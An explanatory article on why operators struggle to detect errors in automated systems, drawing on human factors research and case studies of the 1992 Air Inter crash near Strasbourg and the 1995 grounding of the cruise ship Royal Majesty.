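# Transparency of automated systems for operators: why errors are hard to detect when people and machines reason differently

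## The argument that operators must be able to follow the machine's reasoning

In the study of automation, transparency is the degree to which the person supervising a system can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is part of human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, and much of the literature comes from aviation. Airlines, hospitals, shipping companies and armed forces use systems that give advice or act on their own. They usually leave a person in charge who is responsible for the result, and they expect that person to catch the system's mistakes. Since at least the early 1990s, human factors researchers have argued that people can catch mistakes only if they can follow what the system is doing.

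### Supervising an automated aid

The operator is the person in charge, whether a pilot, an air traffic controller, a clinician or someone who sets an AI agent to work. An automated aid gives the operator information, warnings or recommendations, or acts on the operator's behalf. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, because the operator usually remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator is left with two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes her and notes that people who have moved from operating a system to supervising it often become worse at both.

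Suppose a car's satellite navigation tells the driver to leave the main road two exits before the usual one. There may be a traffic jam ahead, the map may be out of date, the receiver may have placed the car on a parallel road, or someone may have switched on the setting that avoids tolls. The instruction sounds the same in all four cases. A driver who knows the road will at least find it odd, but one in an unfamiliar city has nothing to compare it with and will follow it.

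If the driver does suspect a mistake, she still has to understand and correct it. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, divide the management of an automation error into detecting, understanding and correcting it, and describe the process as poorly understood. Kontogiannis (1999), in *User strategies in recovering from errors in man–machine systems*, divides error recovery in general almost the same way, into detection, explanation and correction. The middle step is easy to overlook, but the right correction depends on it. If the driver's map is out of date, ignoring one instruction may be enough. If the toll setting is on, she will get the same advice at the next exit if she ignores the instruction, so she has to find the setting.

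Operators miss automation errors in two ways. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong. Researchers attribute both to automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on cockpit design, mentions two accidents that fit the description of an omission error, involving a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas. Both crews apparently failed to check the aircraft's configuration before takeoff, and in both aircraft the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. Manufacturers had intended such warnings as a backup, but Billings writes that after years of dependable service,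 pilots were treating them as the primary safeguard.

### From expectation to disagreement

To notice that an output is wrong, an operator needs some idea of what a right one would look like. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published interview data on how flight crews detect errors. The components included keeping a mental model of the flight (a working idea of how it behaves, good enough to predict it), scanning systematically, detecting divergence and expecting errors to occur. People also tend to see what they expect. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists expectation-driven perception among the weaknesses of skilled controllers, along with the detection of rare and unexpected events. So the operator's expectation has to be fairly exact, and it has to come from somewhere other than the aid's own output.

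An operator can check the machine's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results. But this repeats the work the aid was meant to save, and often nobody can do it in the time available or with unaided senses. Alternatively, the operator can rely on a mental model of the machine. An operator who knows how the aid normally responds to similar conditions can notice when it responds differently.

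Both routes can fail when the machine uses different data from the operator, or combines the same data by another method. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises an experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended a left or a right turn and was right about 87% of the time. The students had learned a rule of the sea to pass behind the other ship, which normally means turning right. They followed the aid on 89% of the occasions when it recommended a right turn, but on only 63% when it recommended a left one. The aid was computing which turn would keep the ships further apart with less delay, while the students were applying the rule. Comparing the advice with their own expectation misled them, because a disagreement didn't show which had the better grounds. The distance between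 the ships was more than twice as large when they took the advice as when they refused it.

Agreement between operator and machine is no safer, because nothing prompts a check when the operator finds a wrong answer believable. *Putting a human in the loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people reviewed estimates of how well others had performed and could adjust them. They adjusted 64% of the estimates that were fairly close to the truth and 60% of those in the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off. They also made smaller adjustments to the bad estimates (9.6 against 11.3 on average). The reviewers changed well over half of the estimates they saw, but they could not tell where changes were needed, because people can judge the size of an error only if they have another way to work out the answer.

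If the operator can see which data the aid used and how it weighed them, she can investigate why her judgment differs from its answer. She may find that the aid was missing a fact she knew, or that it used one she didn't know. An answer that seemed plausible will also stop seeming so if she can see that it relied on a false input.

### Coherence and correspondence in the cockpit

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) gives a psychological explanation of why even experts find it hard to follow the machine's reasoning. It draws on the psychologist Ken Hammond's distinction between correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is how accurately a judgment matches the world. A pilot who looks out of the window to judge the height of a ridge is using a correspondence strategy, relying on several cues at once, any of which may mislead. Coherence is logical consistency.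 A pilot uses a coherence strategy when checking that the engine readings, flight mode and navigation display agree with each other and with what is expected at that point in the flight. A judgment can be coherent even if nobody has checked it against the world outside.

Hammond also distinguishes two manners of thinking, analysis and intuition. Analysis proceeds by conscious steps that a person could defend one by one, while intuition produces an answer without them. The two are ends of a continuum, with common sense in between, and people move along it during a single decision. Mosier's example is a pilot who judges the weather from the clouds ahead by intuition, reads the printed forecast analytically, and then picks the safest path by common sense. Either manner can serve either goal in principle, but in practice the cues affect which one is suitable. Size, colour and smell suit intuition,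 while a number whose meaning depends on the mode (a setting that changes what the same input or display value means) does not.

Flying began as a correspondence task. Early airmail pilots followed railway lines, and their aircraft had one landing light angled downward so that they could see the tracks at night. Instruments then gradually replaced outside cues, until a crew could fly between two airports without seeing the ground. Mosier calls the result a hybrid ecology. Engineers have removed most of the uncertainty inside the cockpit, where the displays are precise and nearly always right, but weather and traffic outside are as uncertain as before. Pilots still have to be right about the outside world but often cannot see it, so they rely on coherence among the displays to achieve correspondence, and for long stretches coherence substitutes for it.

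Mosier concludes from this that many, perhaps most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits are coherence errors, in which something in the electronic picture does not fit the rest and the crew does not see it. This happened near Strasbourg in 1992 to a crew whose settings for a normal descent looked much like those for a far steeper one. She also points out that intuitive estimates scatter around the right value, with many small errors, while analytical answers are mostly exact but occasionally far out, because one wrong detail spoils the whole calculation. A pilot who misjudges a distance by eye is usually a little wrong, but one who misreads a mode can be wrong by a factor of several, with no earlier run of small discrepancies to raise suspicion.

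Mosier criticises designers for preferring pictures to numbers wherever possible, and cites experiments which found that pictorial formats bring on intuitive thinking. The attitude indicator, for example, shows a pair of wings instead of degrees of roll, and collision warnings change shape and colour. She grants that pilots can detect some abnormal states very quickly this way. But the pictures hide numbers that stand for different commands in different modes, and automated aids often process the readings beforehand and present only what a designer judged necessary. The data a pilot would need to retrace the system's actions are then several layers down or not available at all. David Woods had described such cockpits as "apparent simplicity, real complexity", and Mosier calls the thinking they demand "apparent intuitiveness, real analysis".

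Much of this is conceptual argument illustrated with accidents, and the paper offers less experimental support. She cites a 2007 study in which she and her colleagues gave pilots diagnostic problems, some with contradictory indications. Pilots who met a contradiction took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more, as they should under the theory. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. She also mentions simulator sessions in which pilots remembered confirming indications of an engine fire that had never been on the display. That result counts against assuming that it is enough to show people more information, since their displays held the evidence against a fire and the pilots recalled the opposite.

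Coherence also has limits. Mosier's confidence that consistent displays are accurate is justified only if the displays get their data independently of each other. If several rely on one faulty sensor, they will agree and all be wrong. She does acknowledge that conditions outside the cockpit can matter more than the displays, writing that a landing with every system in agreement is no use if a truck has stalled on the runway. The crew of a United Airlines DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989 had no coherent system left to consult and had to fly by eye and feel.

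### Billings's requirements

Mosier takes her design principles from Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and adds one of her own, that displays should prompt the kind of thinking the task needs. Billings's 1991 version starts from United States regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give the pilot almost unlimited authority to secure it. To command, the pilot must take an active part, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the automation that flies it, and so needs a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automated systems because they fail, and digital computers in particular are likely to fail in unforeseen ways at unforeseen times.

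Billings argues that monitoring in turn requires the systems to be predictable. The pilot judges the automation against an internal model formed from knowledge of its normal behaviour, and can quickly spot a departure and recognise a failure only if that behaviour is regular. He adds that pilot and machine should each know the other's intent, because a monitor who does not know what the other is trying to do cannot tell whether an action is a mistake or intended. He also wants the machine to monitor the pilot, since pilots fail too.

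Billings argues for keeping a person in the system because people are good at picking out signals in noise, can reason under uncertainty, and can form abstractions that carry over to situations no designer foresaw. The last of these is the most important for supervision. Automation tends to be brittle, meaning it can fail abruptly outside the conditions its designers had in mind. The operator is there to step in under those conditions, but that is also when a mental model built on normal behaviour helps least.

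### Three demands on design

By this reasoning, an operator can supervise a system only if they can trace its rationale, predict its activity, and get feedback that changes when something goes wrong.

A rationale is the data, rules and weighing that led the system to its recommendation. It is traceable if the operator can get from the recommendation back to the raw data, meaning the readings or records the system started from. Predictability is not enough for a system that gives advice. A pilot can learn how an autopilot levels off at a chosen altitude and expect it to do the same each time, but people consult a diagnostic program about cases whose answers they don't already know. If the system learns, even its general behaviour may change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that operators will find it increasingly difficult to keep an accurate mental model of such systems,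 and calls for making the systems' logic visible to compensate for gaps in that model.

Predictability matters most when the system acts rather than only advises. The operator needs to know which mode is active and what the system will do next in that mode, early enough to intervene. Without that knowledge, the operator can't tell whether an unexpected climb or turn is an error or correct behaviour under a setting someone forgot.

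Feedback is what a system shows about its state, its inputs and the effects of its actions, and it is informative only if a failure makes it look different. A review of failure detection by the research organisation MITRE describes 1960s experiments in which people used controls to cancel out an error on a display while experimenters suddenly changed how strongly the controls responded, or reversed them. One study found that people quickly noticed increases and reversals, which it attributed to the large errors these failures produced when uncorrected. A later study found that detection times varied widely for the same kinds of failure, so the matter was not settled, but the review reasonably concludes that how noticeable a failure is matters critically. Many automated systems make failures less noticeable by compensating for them. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 accident off San Francisco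 among cases where the crew either was not warned or did not notice that automated devices were working at their limits.

An automated system can produce more output without giving operators better feedback. In November 2010 an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst after takeoff from Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew worked through a huge number of alerts, which often directed them to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The alerting logic could not account for the wider situation. The pilots made progress when they set the list aside and asked which systems still worked, and they landed safely.

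### Transparency, reliability and the evidence that would count against the argument

The National Academies committee adopts "the understandability and predictability of the system" as its definition of transparency and divides it into display transparency, which shows the operator the system's actions in real time, and explainability, which gives the logic behind an action, usually afterwards. When time is short, the committee expects explanations to help mainly with the next decision, because people cannot absorb them under pressure. Other researchers grade transparency in levels, from what the system is doing, to why, to what it predicts will happen.

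Transparency is distinct from reliability, which is how often the system is right, and a system can have either without the other. Pharmer and colleagues treat the two as separate influences on whether people depend on an aid, alongside the difficulty of the problem and how much of the decision the aid takes over. Knowing the success rate helps an operator decide how much to rely on the aid in general, but it doesn't show when the aid is wrong. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so the operator needs some sign in each case of whether to trust the output.

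Trust alone is a poor measure of success, though users often want explanations so that they can trust a system. A study reported by Georgia Tech (2026) found that older adults are unlikely to trust voice assistants that do not clearly explain their suggestions. Research reviewed by the National Academies found that explanations tend to raise trust, sometimes even when they give the user no meaningful new information, but that they also risk causing over-reliance.

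Average performance can also mislead, because it can improve even when operators get no better at detecting the aid's errors. Suppose an aid recommends one of two turns and is right 87.5% of the time, and its users cannot tell good advice from bad. If they follow it 71% of the time and otherwise take the other turn, they choose correctly on about 66% of trials. If a new display merely persuades them to follow it 90% of the time, they choose correctly on 80% of trials but avoid only 10% of the aid's errors, down from 29%. For the argument to hold, transparency has to widen the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It would count against the argument if operators who could see the rationale, and had time to use it, accepted wrong advice at least as often as those who could not see it.

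Pharmer and colleagues partly ran such a test. They repeated the ship task in two experiments with an aid that gave the wrong turn on 4 of 32 trials. In one, they told participants which factors the aid considered, and compliance and performance both improved on the earlier study. They had also changed the aid to account for the rule about passing behind, so some of the gain may come from advice that suited the students better. In the other experiment, half the participants saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, which improved neither their compliance nor the safety of their manoeuvres. This counts against the idea that any added information about an aid will help, but it isn't conclusive, because overall compliance includes following both right and wrong advice. A defender could also fairly reply that a confidence figure gives the user no rationale to trace.

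*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, offers a rival explanation for missed automation errors, which is mainly that operators fail to look, or look without taking in what they see. If that is the main cause, operators may not read a fuller rationale on the screen, and a lighter workload might help more. Inattention can explain some failures and hard-to-follow reasoning others, and telling them apart requires a record of what the operator looked at. To test the argument for transparency, researchers need cases where the operator studied the raw data and still accepted the wrong answer, rather than cases where the operator never opened it.

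## An airliner at Strasbourg, 1992: one setting with two meanings

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot was engaged and the aircraft was descending about four times as fast as it should have been, but neither pilot remarked on it. In the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), a commission of investigation concluded that the crew had probably commanded the steep descent unintentionally.

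### The approach

It was dark and the aircraft was in cloud. The captain had planned to follow an instrument landing beam down towards one end of the runway and then circle by eye to land from the other end. The controller expected a straight approach using a radio beacon near the airport, which gives direction and distance but no guidance on height. They discovered the difference only when the aircraft was close to the beacon and too high to go straight in. When the controller warned that three departing aircraft would delay the captain's plan, the captain changed to the beacon approach. He accepted the controller's offer of radar headings to shorten the route.

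While flying away from the airport, the captain briefed the new approach. The chart gave the slope as 5.5%, which he correctly converted to an angle of 3.3 degrees. The descent was to begin 11 nautical miles from the beacon. The turn back towards the airport was too tight, and the co-pilot warned twice that they were turning inside the approach track. So in the last minute before the descent, the captain was correcting the heading and calling for flaps, and both pilots were watching the aircraft's sideways position.

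### One knob for two kinds of descent

A pilot gives the A320's autopilot its targets on the flight control unit, a panel just below the windscreen. A push-button in the middle of the panel switches between two pairs of modes. In the first pair, the autopilot holds a compass heading and a vertical speed, in feet per minute. In the second, it holds a track over the ground and a flight path angle, in degrees. The same knob sets the vertical target in both pairs, and in 1992 the same window displayed it in nearly the same form. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

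An angle fixes how much height the aircraft loses for each foot it moves forward, so the descent rate depends on its speed. At an assumed ground speed of 145 knots, or about 14,680 feet a minute, an angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of about 850 feet a minute (14,680 × tan 3.3°). In vertical-speed mode, the setting of 33 commands 3,300 feet a minute at any speed, which at 145 knots makes a path of nearly 13 degrees. The Air Inter aircraft's ground speed was about 170 knots when the descent began, which gives a path of about 11 degrees, the angle at which the commission calculated that it hit the mountain.

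Small letters in the window identified the mode, but the numerals were three times their size, and a pilot could read the letters only from directly in front. The layout of the controls also made the mode easy to forget. To start a descent, the captain only had to turn and pull the knob in one continuous movement, and the mode button was some distance away. A button next to the knob was identical to the mode button but switched the altitude display to metres. The captain had been using heading mode, which was paired with vertical speed mode, to follow the controller's instructions. Air Inter's procedure was to change to the other pair of modes before the turn. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report suggests that he may have delayed the change because heading mode made the instructions easier to follow.

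### What the investigators established

Fire destroyed the main flight data recorder. A second recorder survived, but it did not store the selected mode or the number in the window, and the pilots never mentioned either. The commission therefore calculated how the aircraft would have flown in each mode and compared the results with the recorded flight. In flight-path-angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, would have produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute, but the aircraft had settled at 3,300.

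Another clue to the autopilot's mode was how it began the descent. It first made a fixed, limited change of pitch, and would start to relax this only when the vertical speed came within 1,050 feet a minute of the target. That left a small jolt in the recording at about 2,250 feet a minute, which points to a target of 3,300. In angle mode at its steepest setting, the jolt would have come at about 1,965 feet a minute. The commission concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode and had been in the same pair of modes since the start of the last turn.

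The captain's intention can only be inferred. The commission rated two explanations as "quite probable". In one, he believed he was in flight-path-angle mode, having forgotten to change modes or pressed the wrong button. In the other, he meant to stay in vertical-speed mode but dialled 33 out of habit, because he had just briefed that figure. The commission did not rule out a fault in the panel, since one aircraft had altered the selected value three times, but considered it very improbable. Later accounts tend to simplify this. The passage from Billings that Mosier quotes gives only the confusion of modes, as something "believed". The FAA calls that error highly probable, which is stronger than the commission's wording.

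The two explanations describe different mistakes. If the captain thought the system was in the angle mode, he made a mode error, which means acting as though a system is in one mode when it is in another. If he dialled the briefed number by habit, he knew the mode but entered the wrong target. The two-digit format would have helped hide either mistake, because the number in the window looked like the one he had in mind.

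### What the crew could see

A pilot who is wrong about the mode will predict the wrong behaviour and then check the aircraft against that prediction. Here the captain would have expected to descend at about 850 feet a minute and found the digits he expected in the window. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot towards the selected path, compares the aircraft's path with the command. Its bars were centred because the aircraft was following the command. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report notes that pilots read centred bars as a sign that all is well. In Mosier's terms these displays were coherent, as they would have been on a correct descent.

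Other instruments did show the problem. The sequence below comes from the commission's reconstruction.

| Time before impact | The aircraft | What the pilots saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 58 seconds | The descent begins | Neither pilot calls out the change of mode |
| 44 seconds | Descent rate passes 1,000 feet a minute | The vertical speed needle is moving down its scale |
| About 40 seconds | Descent rate passes 2,000 feet a minute | The needle reaches its stop and turns amber |
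| 32 seconds | The aircraft drops below the correct slope | Airspeed is rising |
| 28 seconds | Airspeed reaches 192 knots | The captain extends the airbrakes |
| 18 seconds | The aircraft is 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance | Neither pilot calls out the height check |
| 16 seconds | The descent continues | The captain says they must watch that "it doesn't descend" |
| 1 second | About 200 feet above the ground | An automatic voice announces the height |

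The flaps had briefly pushed the aircraft upwards as the descent began, so it was on or above the correct slope for the first 26 seconds, and a height check in that time would have shown nothing dangerous. The crew's best chance of noticing the mistake was on the vertical speed indicator, but its scale ended at 2,000 feet a minute. Above that, it displayed the rate as two digits, in hundreds of feet a minute, so at 3,300 feet a minute it would have read 33, the same digits the captain had selected.

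The captain's use of the airbrakes suggests that he saw on the display that the speed was too high and dealt with it without asking why it was rising. The commission took this as a sign of almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he had asked, or what he thought he had asked. It also found that both pilots had largely stopped monitoring height because they were busy with the sideways correction. Strasbourg is therefore an imperfect test of the argument for transparency, because the indications of a steep descent were on the panel and the crew were mostly not looking at them.

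### Surprises on the flight management system

The Strasbourg pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, so their difficulties might have come from inexperience with the aircraft. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined how other pilots coped with similar automation, the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. This set of computers plans the route and steers the aircraft along it.

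Researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. They also asked the pilots to describe particular incidents. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates the descent path. Twenty-five reports described pilots who could not picture the path the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate or understand what it did.

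In one incident the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where its display showed the descent would begin. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the aircraft had slowed from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The pilots knew how to use the descent function, but not that it depended on an entry they had made much earlier.

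Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. The system changes mode by itself when it reaches a target, for example when it levels off at a chosen altitude, and also to protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects a vertical speed that would take the airspeed outside its limits, the system can switch to another mode, which may sharply change the aircraft's rate of climb or descent. The A320 had a similar protection, but at Strasbourg the airspeed never reached the 204 knots needed to trigger it.

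Pilots can easily miss automatic mode changes. After pressing a button, a trained pilot checks the mode display to confirm the result, but when the computer makes the change, the only prompt to check is on the display itself. On the A320, a white box appeared around the new mode for ten seconds. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report, a pilot could read the mode only when looking within about two degrees of it. A pilot looking elsewhere on the same screen might notice the box appear but would have to shift their gaze to read the mode. One working on a navigation problem on the next screen could miss the box altogether.

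Only 15% of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those who had run into problems were probably more likely to do so. The number of reports shows which problems came to mind, not how often they occurred. Many of the reports (54) were about rejected data entries, which often arose because the airline was running three versions of the software. But Sarter and Woods reached the same conclusion when they observed simulator sessions with crews who were converting to this kind of aircraft. Pilots became proficient at standard operations, but even those with considerable airline experience had trouble following the system's behaviour in some situations and did not fully understand how its functions fitted together. In a later experiment, the two researchers built a simulated flight around events chosen to expose such gaps in understanding. The pilots could make the system work in routine conditions,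 and the gaps threatened their performance mainly when something abnormal happened and time was short.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy was to change how the panel showed vertical speed. The FAA reports that the A320's panel was later altered to display it as "-3300", which is unlikely to be mistaken for an angle of 3.3 degrees. The French commission had also asked for the selected vertical target to appear on the pilot's main flight display. Airbus taught crews to check their panel selections on that display, but they could not do this for vertical speed or flight path angle because the display did not include them. These changes make good sense, but the case for them rests on analysis, not on trials with pilots. The commission acknowledged that its judgments about the displays were subjective and that it could not prove the layout had caused the crew's error.

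Spoken mode announcements are a cheaper safeguard. Air Inter required its pilots to call out each mode change, which should make one pilot read the display and give the other a chance to object. The Strasbourg crew left out many of these calls, and the commission found signs that the habit weakened after pilots finished training and flew regular airline service. Because the calls depend on discipline, they are likely to be missed when the crew is busiest, which is also when mode errors are most likely.

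Pilots can feel a signal even when their eyes are occupied. On many airliners the throttle levers move when the computer changes the engine power, but on the A320 they stay still. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism report concluded that moving levers would have done very little to alert the captain, since they would have moved in the direction he expected and stopped close to the right position. *Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared visual cues, vibrations on the skin, and the two together in a simulator. Vibration helped pilots detect more uncommanded mode changes and respond faster, without interfering with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time. It might still have done little at Strasbourg, because the captain had just commanded a descent. He would have expected a signal that the mode had changed, and would still have had to read which mode he was in.

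The most useful evidence for training comes from comparing two groups of pilots in the 1993 survey. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 54% said there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11% of those who had flown such aircraft before. But 42% of the experienced pilots were still surprised by the automation, compared with 72% of the newcomers. The experienced group contained just 19 pilots, so the figures are rough, but they fit the idea that a pilot can know what every mode does without knowing which one is active.

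A ground proximity warning sounds when the aircraft approaches terrain too fast, whatever the reason, so it works even if the pilot does not understand the mode. Air Inter had not fitted one to this aircraft because it had seen many false alarms in early trials. The commission calculated that the warning would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact, and that an average crew would have needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent. The commission did not claim that the device would have saved the flight, because crews in other accidents had disbelieved warnings that contradicted their own sense of where they were.

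### Whether the crew's training was the main failing

Some evidence supports a simpler explanation of the accident. The pilots had never flown together, and the FAA emphasises how little they communicated. They omitted required calls and did not check their height at nine miles, where the aircraft was already 550 feet too low. A crew following the normal procedure would have had a good chance of catching the error with the existing displays. The airline evidently saw inexperience as a problem, since from April 1992 it stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320. Flight International reports that a court acquitted Bernard Ziegler, formerly Airbus's chief engineer, on charges relating to the aircraft's design, but the verdict concerned criminal liability and did not settle whether a clearer panel would have helped.

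The commission accepted that poor teamwork was one of the main factors, but it looked further for two reasons. Pilots training on the A320 made many errors of this type, and some continued to make them in service. In two similar incidents, the crews learned from a ground proximity warning that they were not in the descent mode they had thought. The commission also expected some crews to neglect their cross-checks again, however well airlines trained them. These are good reasons not to treat Strasbourg as the failure of one unusually weak crew. Better procedure might well have saved this flight, but the next tired or overloaded pilot would still have had a panel on which a dangerous descent looked almost the same as a normal one.

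## The cruise ship Royal Majesty, 1995: feedback that did not show the failure

The Strasbourg pilots had an instrument that showed their steep descent. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the main display showed the ship on its planned track for more than a day while it drifted 17 nautical miles to the west. On the night of 10 June 1995, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began with a loose antenna cable.

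### From satellite positions to estimates

The ship left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June. It took its position from a GPS receiver accurate to within about 100 metres. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable began to separate at its connector. The satellite signal dropped out, returned briefly, and was lost permanently at about 1.12 pm. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have kicked it or tripped over it, but the NTSB could not establish what had pulled it loose.

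The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. The estimate didn't account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew by about half a mile an hour on average, too slowly for any one position to look wrong compared with the one before.

The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps, about as loud as a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in total. From then on, its small screen showed SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. These letters were much smaller than the coordinates, which kept the same size and format. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

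### Why the autopilot used the estimates

The autopilot, made by STN Atlas, steered the ship along a programmed track and supplied the map on the radar screen. Raytheon had made the GPS receiver. The two devices communicated through an industry standard in which each message carried a tag for the type of device that sent it. The standard's list of operating modes did not include dead reckoning, so Raytheon's designers had the receiver keep the GPS tag in that mode and change a marker from "valid" to "invalid". STN Atlas's designers assumed that a GPS receiver without satellite signals would send blank positions, stop sending, or repeat the same position, and they did not program the autopilot to read the marker.

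The autopilot gave good feedback for the failures its designers had foreseen. If the positions had gone blank, it would have switched to its own estimate and highlighted this on every display. If the position had stopped changing, it would have sounded a loud alarm. Tests after the accident showed that the receiver sent an unchanging position when it had neither satellite signals nor heading and speed data. But the cruise line had set up the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning when it lost the satellites, so the position kept changing and did not trigger the alarm.

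The autopilot sounded that alarm if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check worked while the receiver had satellite signals. After the receiver lost them, both devices calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so their positions agreed and neither device detected the drift.

The map had the same defect because it plotted the estimated position, which the autopilot steered to keep on the planned track. The ship would therefore have appeared on track however far it drifted. When the captain checked the display that evening, it showed the ship within 200 metres of the planned track.

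### The checks the officers had

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the map but was not an independent check on it. If they kept to the schedule, they read the receiver's screen about thirty times without taking in the letters SOL and DR. All of them testified that they knew what the letters meant.

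The officers had also seen the receiver's status letters many times before, when the satellite signal failed for a few minutes, probably because of interference or because the ship's structure blocked the antenna. During those failures the map would jump about and the loud position alarm would usually sound. The NTSB concluded that the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of the status letters. It called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry, and compared the officers with the Northwest crew at Detroit, who had apparently relied on the takeoff warning. On this voyage the alarm stayed silent and the map moved smoothly, so the officers had reason to think the signal was good.

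A second receiver in the chart room used Loran-C, a system of land-based radio stations. After the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The second officer testified that he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them only about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the gap would have been about 14 miles by 5 pm, and investigators found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C. The NTSB concluded that nobody had made deliberate cross-checks.

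The depth sounder might also have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding if its alarm had been set to the usual 3 metres of water under the keel. It was still at zero, the setting for harbours.

At about 6.45 pm the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that happened to lie in the expected direction at the expected time. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye, and he did not think he needed to, since the GPS and the map matched what he expected. The second officer, who took the next watch, never saw the second buoy. He told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might not have detected it.

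Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also reduced his radar's range from 12 miles to 6. When the master ran to the bridge and switched on another radar, set to a 12-mile range, Nantucket appeared less than 10 miles away.

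Poor displays don't fully excuse the crew, and the NTSB's finding of probable cause included the second officer's inaction, along with over-reliance on automation, inadequate training and faulty design. But both officers used the display to explain away what was outside the window. The second officer could hardly have reasoned as he did if the map had displayed "estimated position, no satellite fix for 32 hours". In McBride, Rogers and Fisk's terms, the crew failed at detection. Correction would have been easy, since they could have switched the autopilot to Loran-C.

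### What makes feedback informative

Feedback should show the actual state of the equipment, not the commanded state. A light that comes on when a valve is ordered to close does not show that the valve has closed. The Royal Majesty's map had a similar weakness, because it showed how well the ship was following the track according to the autopilot's own data. Operators also need to know the source of a value. A latitude looked the same on the receiver whether it was measured by satellite or estimated by dead reckoning, although the dead-reckoning estimate became less accurate every hour.

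Timing and prominence also matter. The chirp sounded almost at once, when the ship was still close to Bermuda and the crew had more than a day to find the fault, but it lasted only one second and did not repeat. The letters stayed on the display for the whole voyage but were too small to be noticed easily. Neither signal reached the console. Nobody had commanded the mode change, so no officer had a reason to check for it. Sklar and Sarter's vibrating cues addressed this part of the problem by helping pilots notice uncommanded mode changes.

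Above all, a failed system has to look different from a healthy one. How much an operator can learn from a display depends on how often it looks normal in each condition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 1,000 checks takes place when the system has failed, and that a healthy system looks normal 99% of the time. The table gives the results of 100,000 checks with two displays, one that looks normal during 95% of failures and one that looks normal during only 2%.

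| In 100,000 checks | Display that looks normal in 95% of failures | Display that looks normal in 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, looks normal | 98,901 | 98,901 |
| Failed, looks normal | 95 | 2 |
| Healthy, looks abnormal | 999 | 999 |
| Failed, looks abnormal | 5 | 98 |
| Chance of failure if it looks normal | 0.096% | 0.002% |
| Chance of failure if it looks abnormal | 0.5% | 8.9% |

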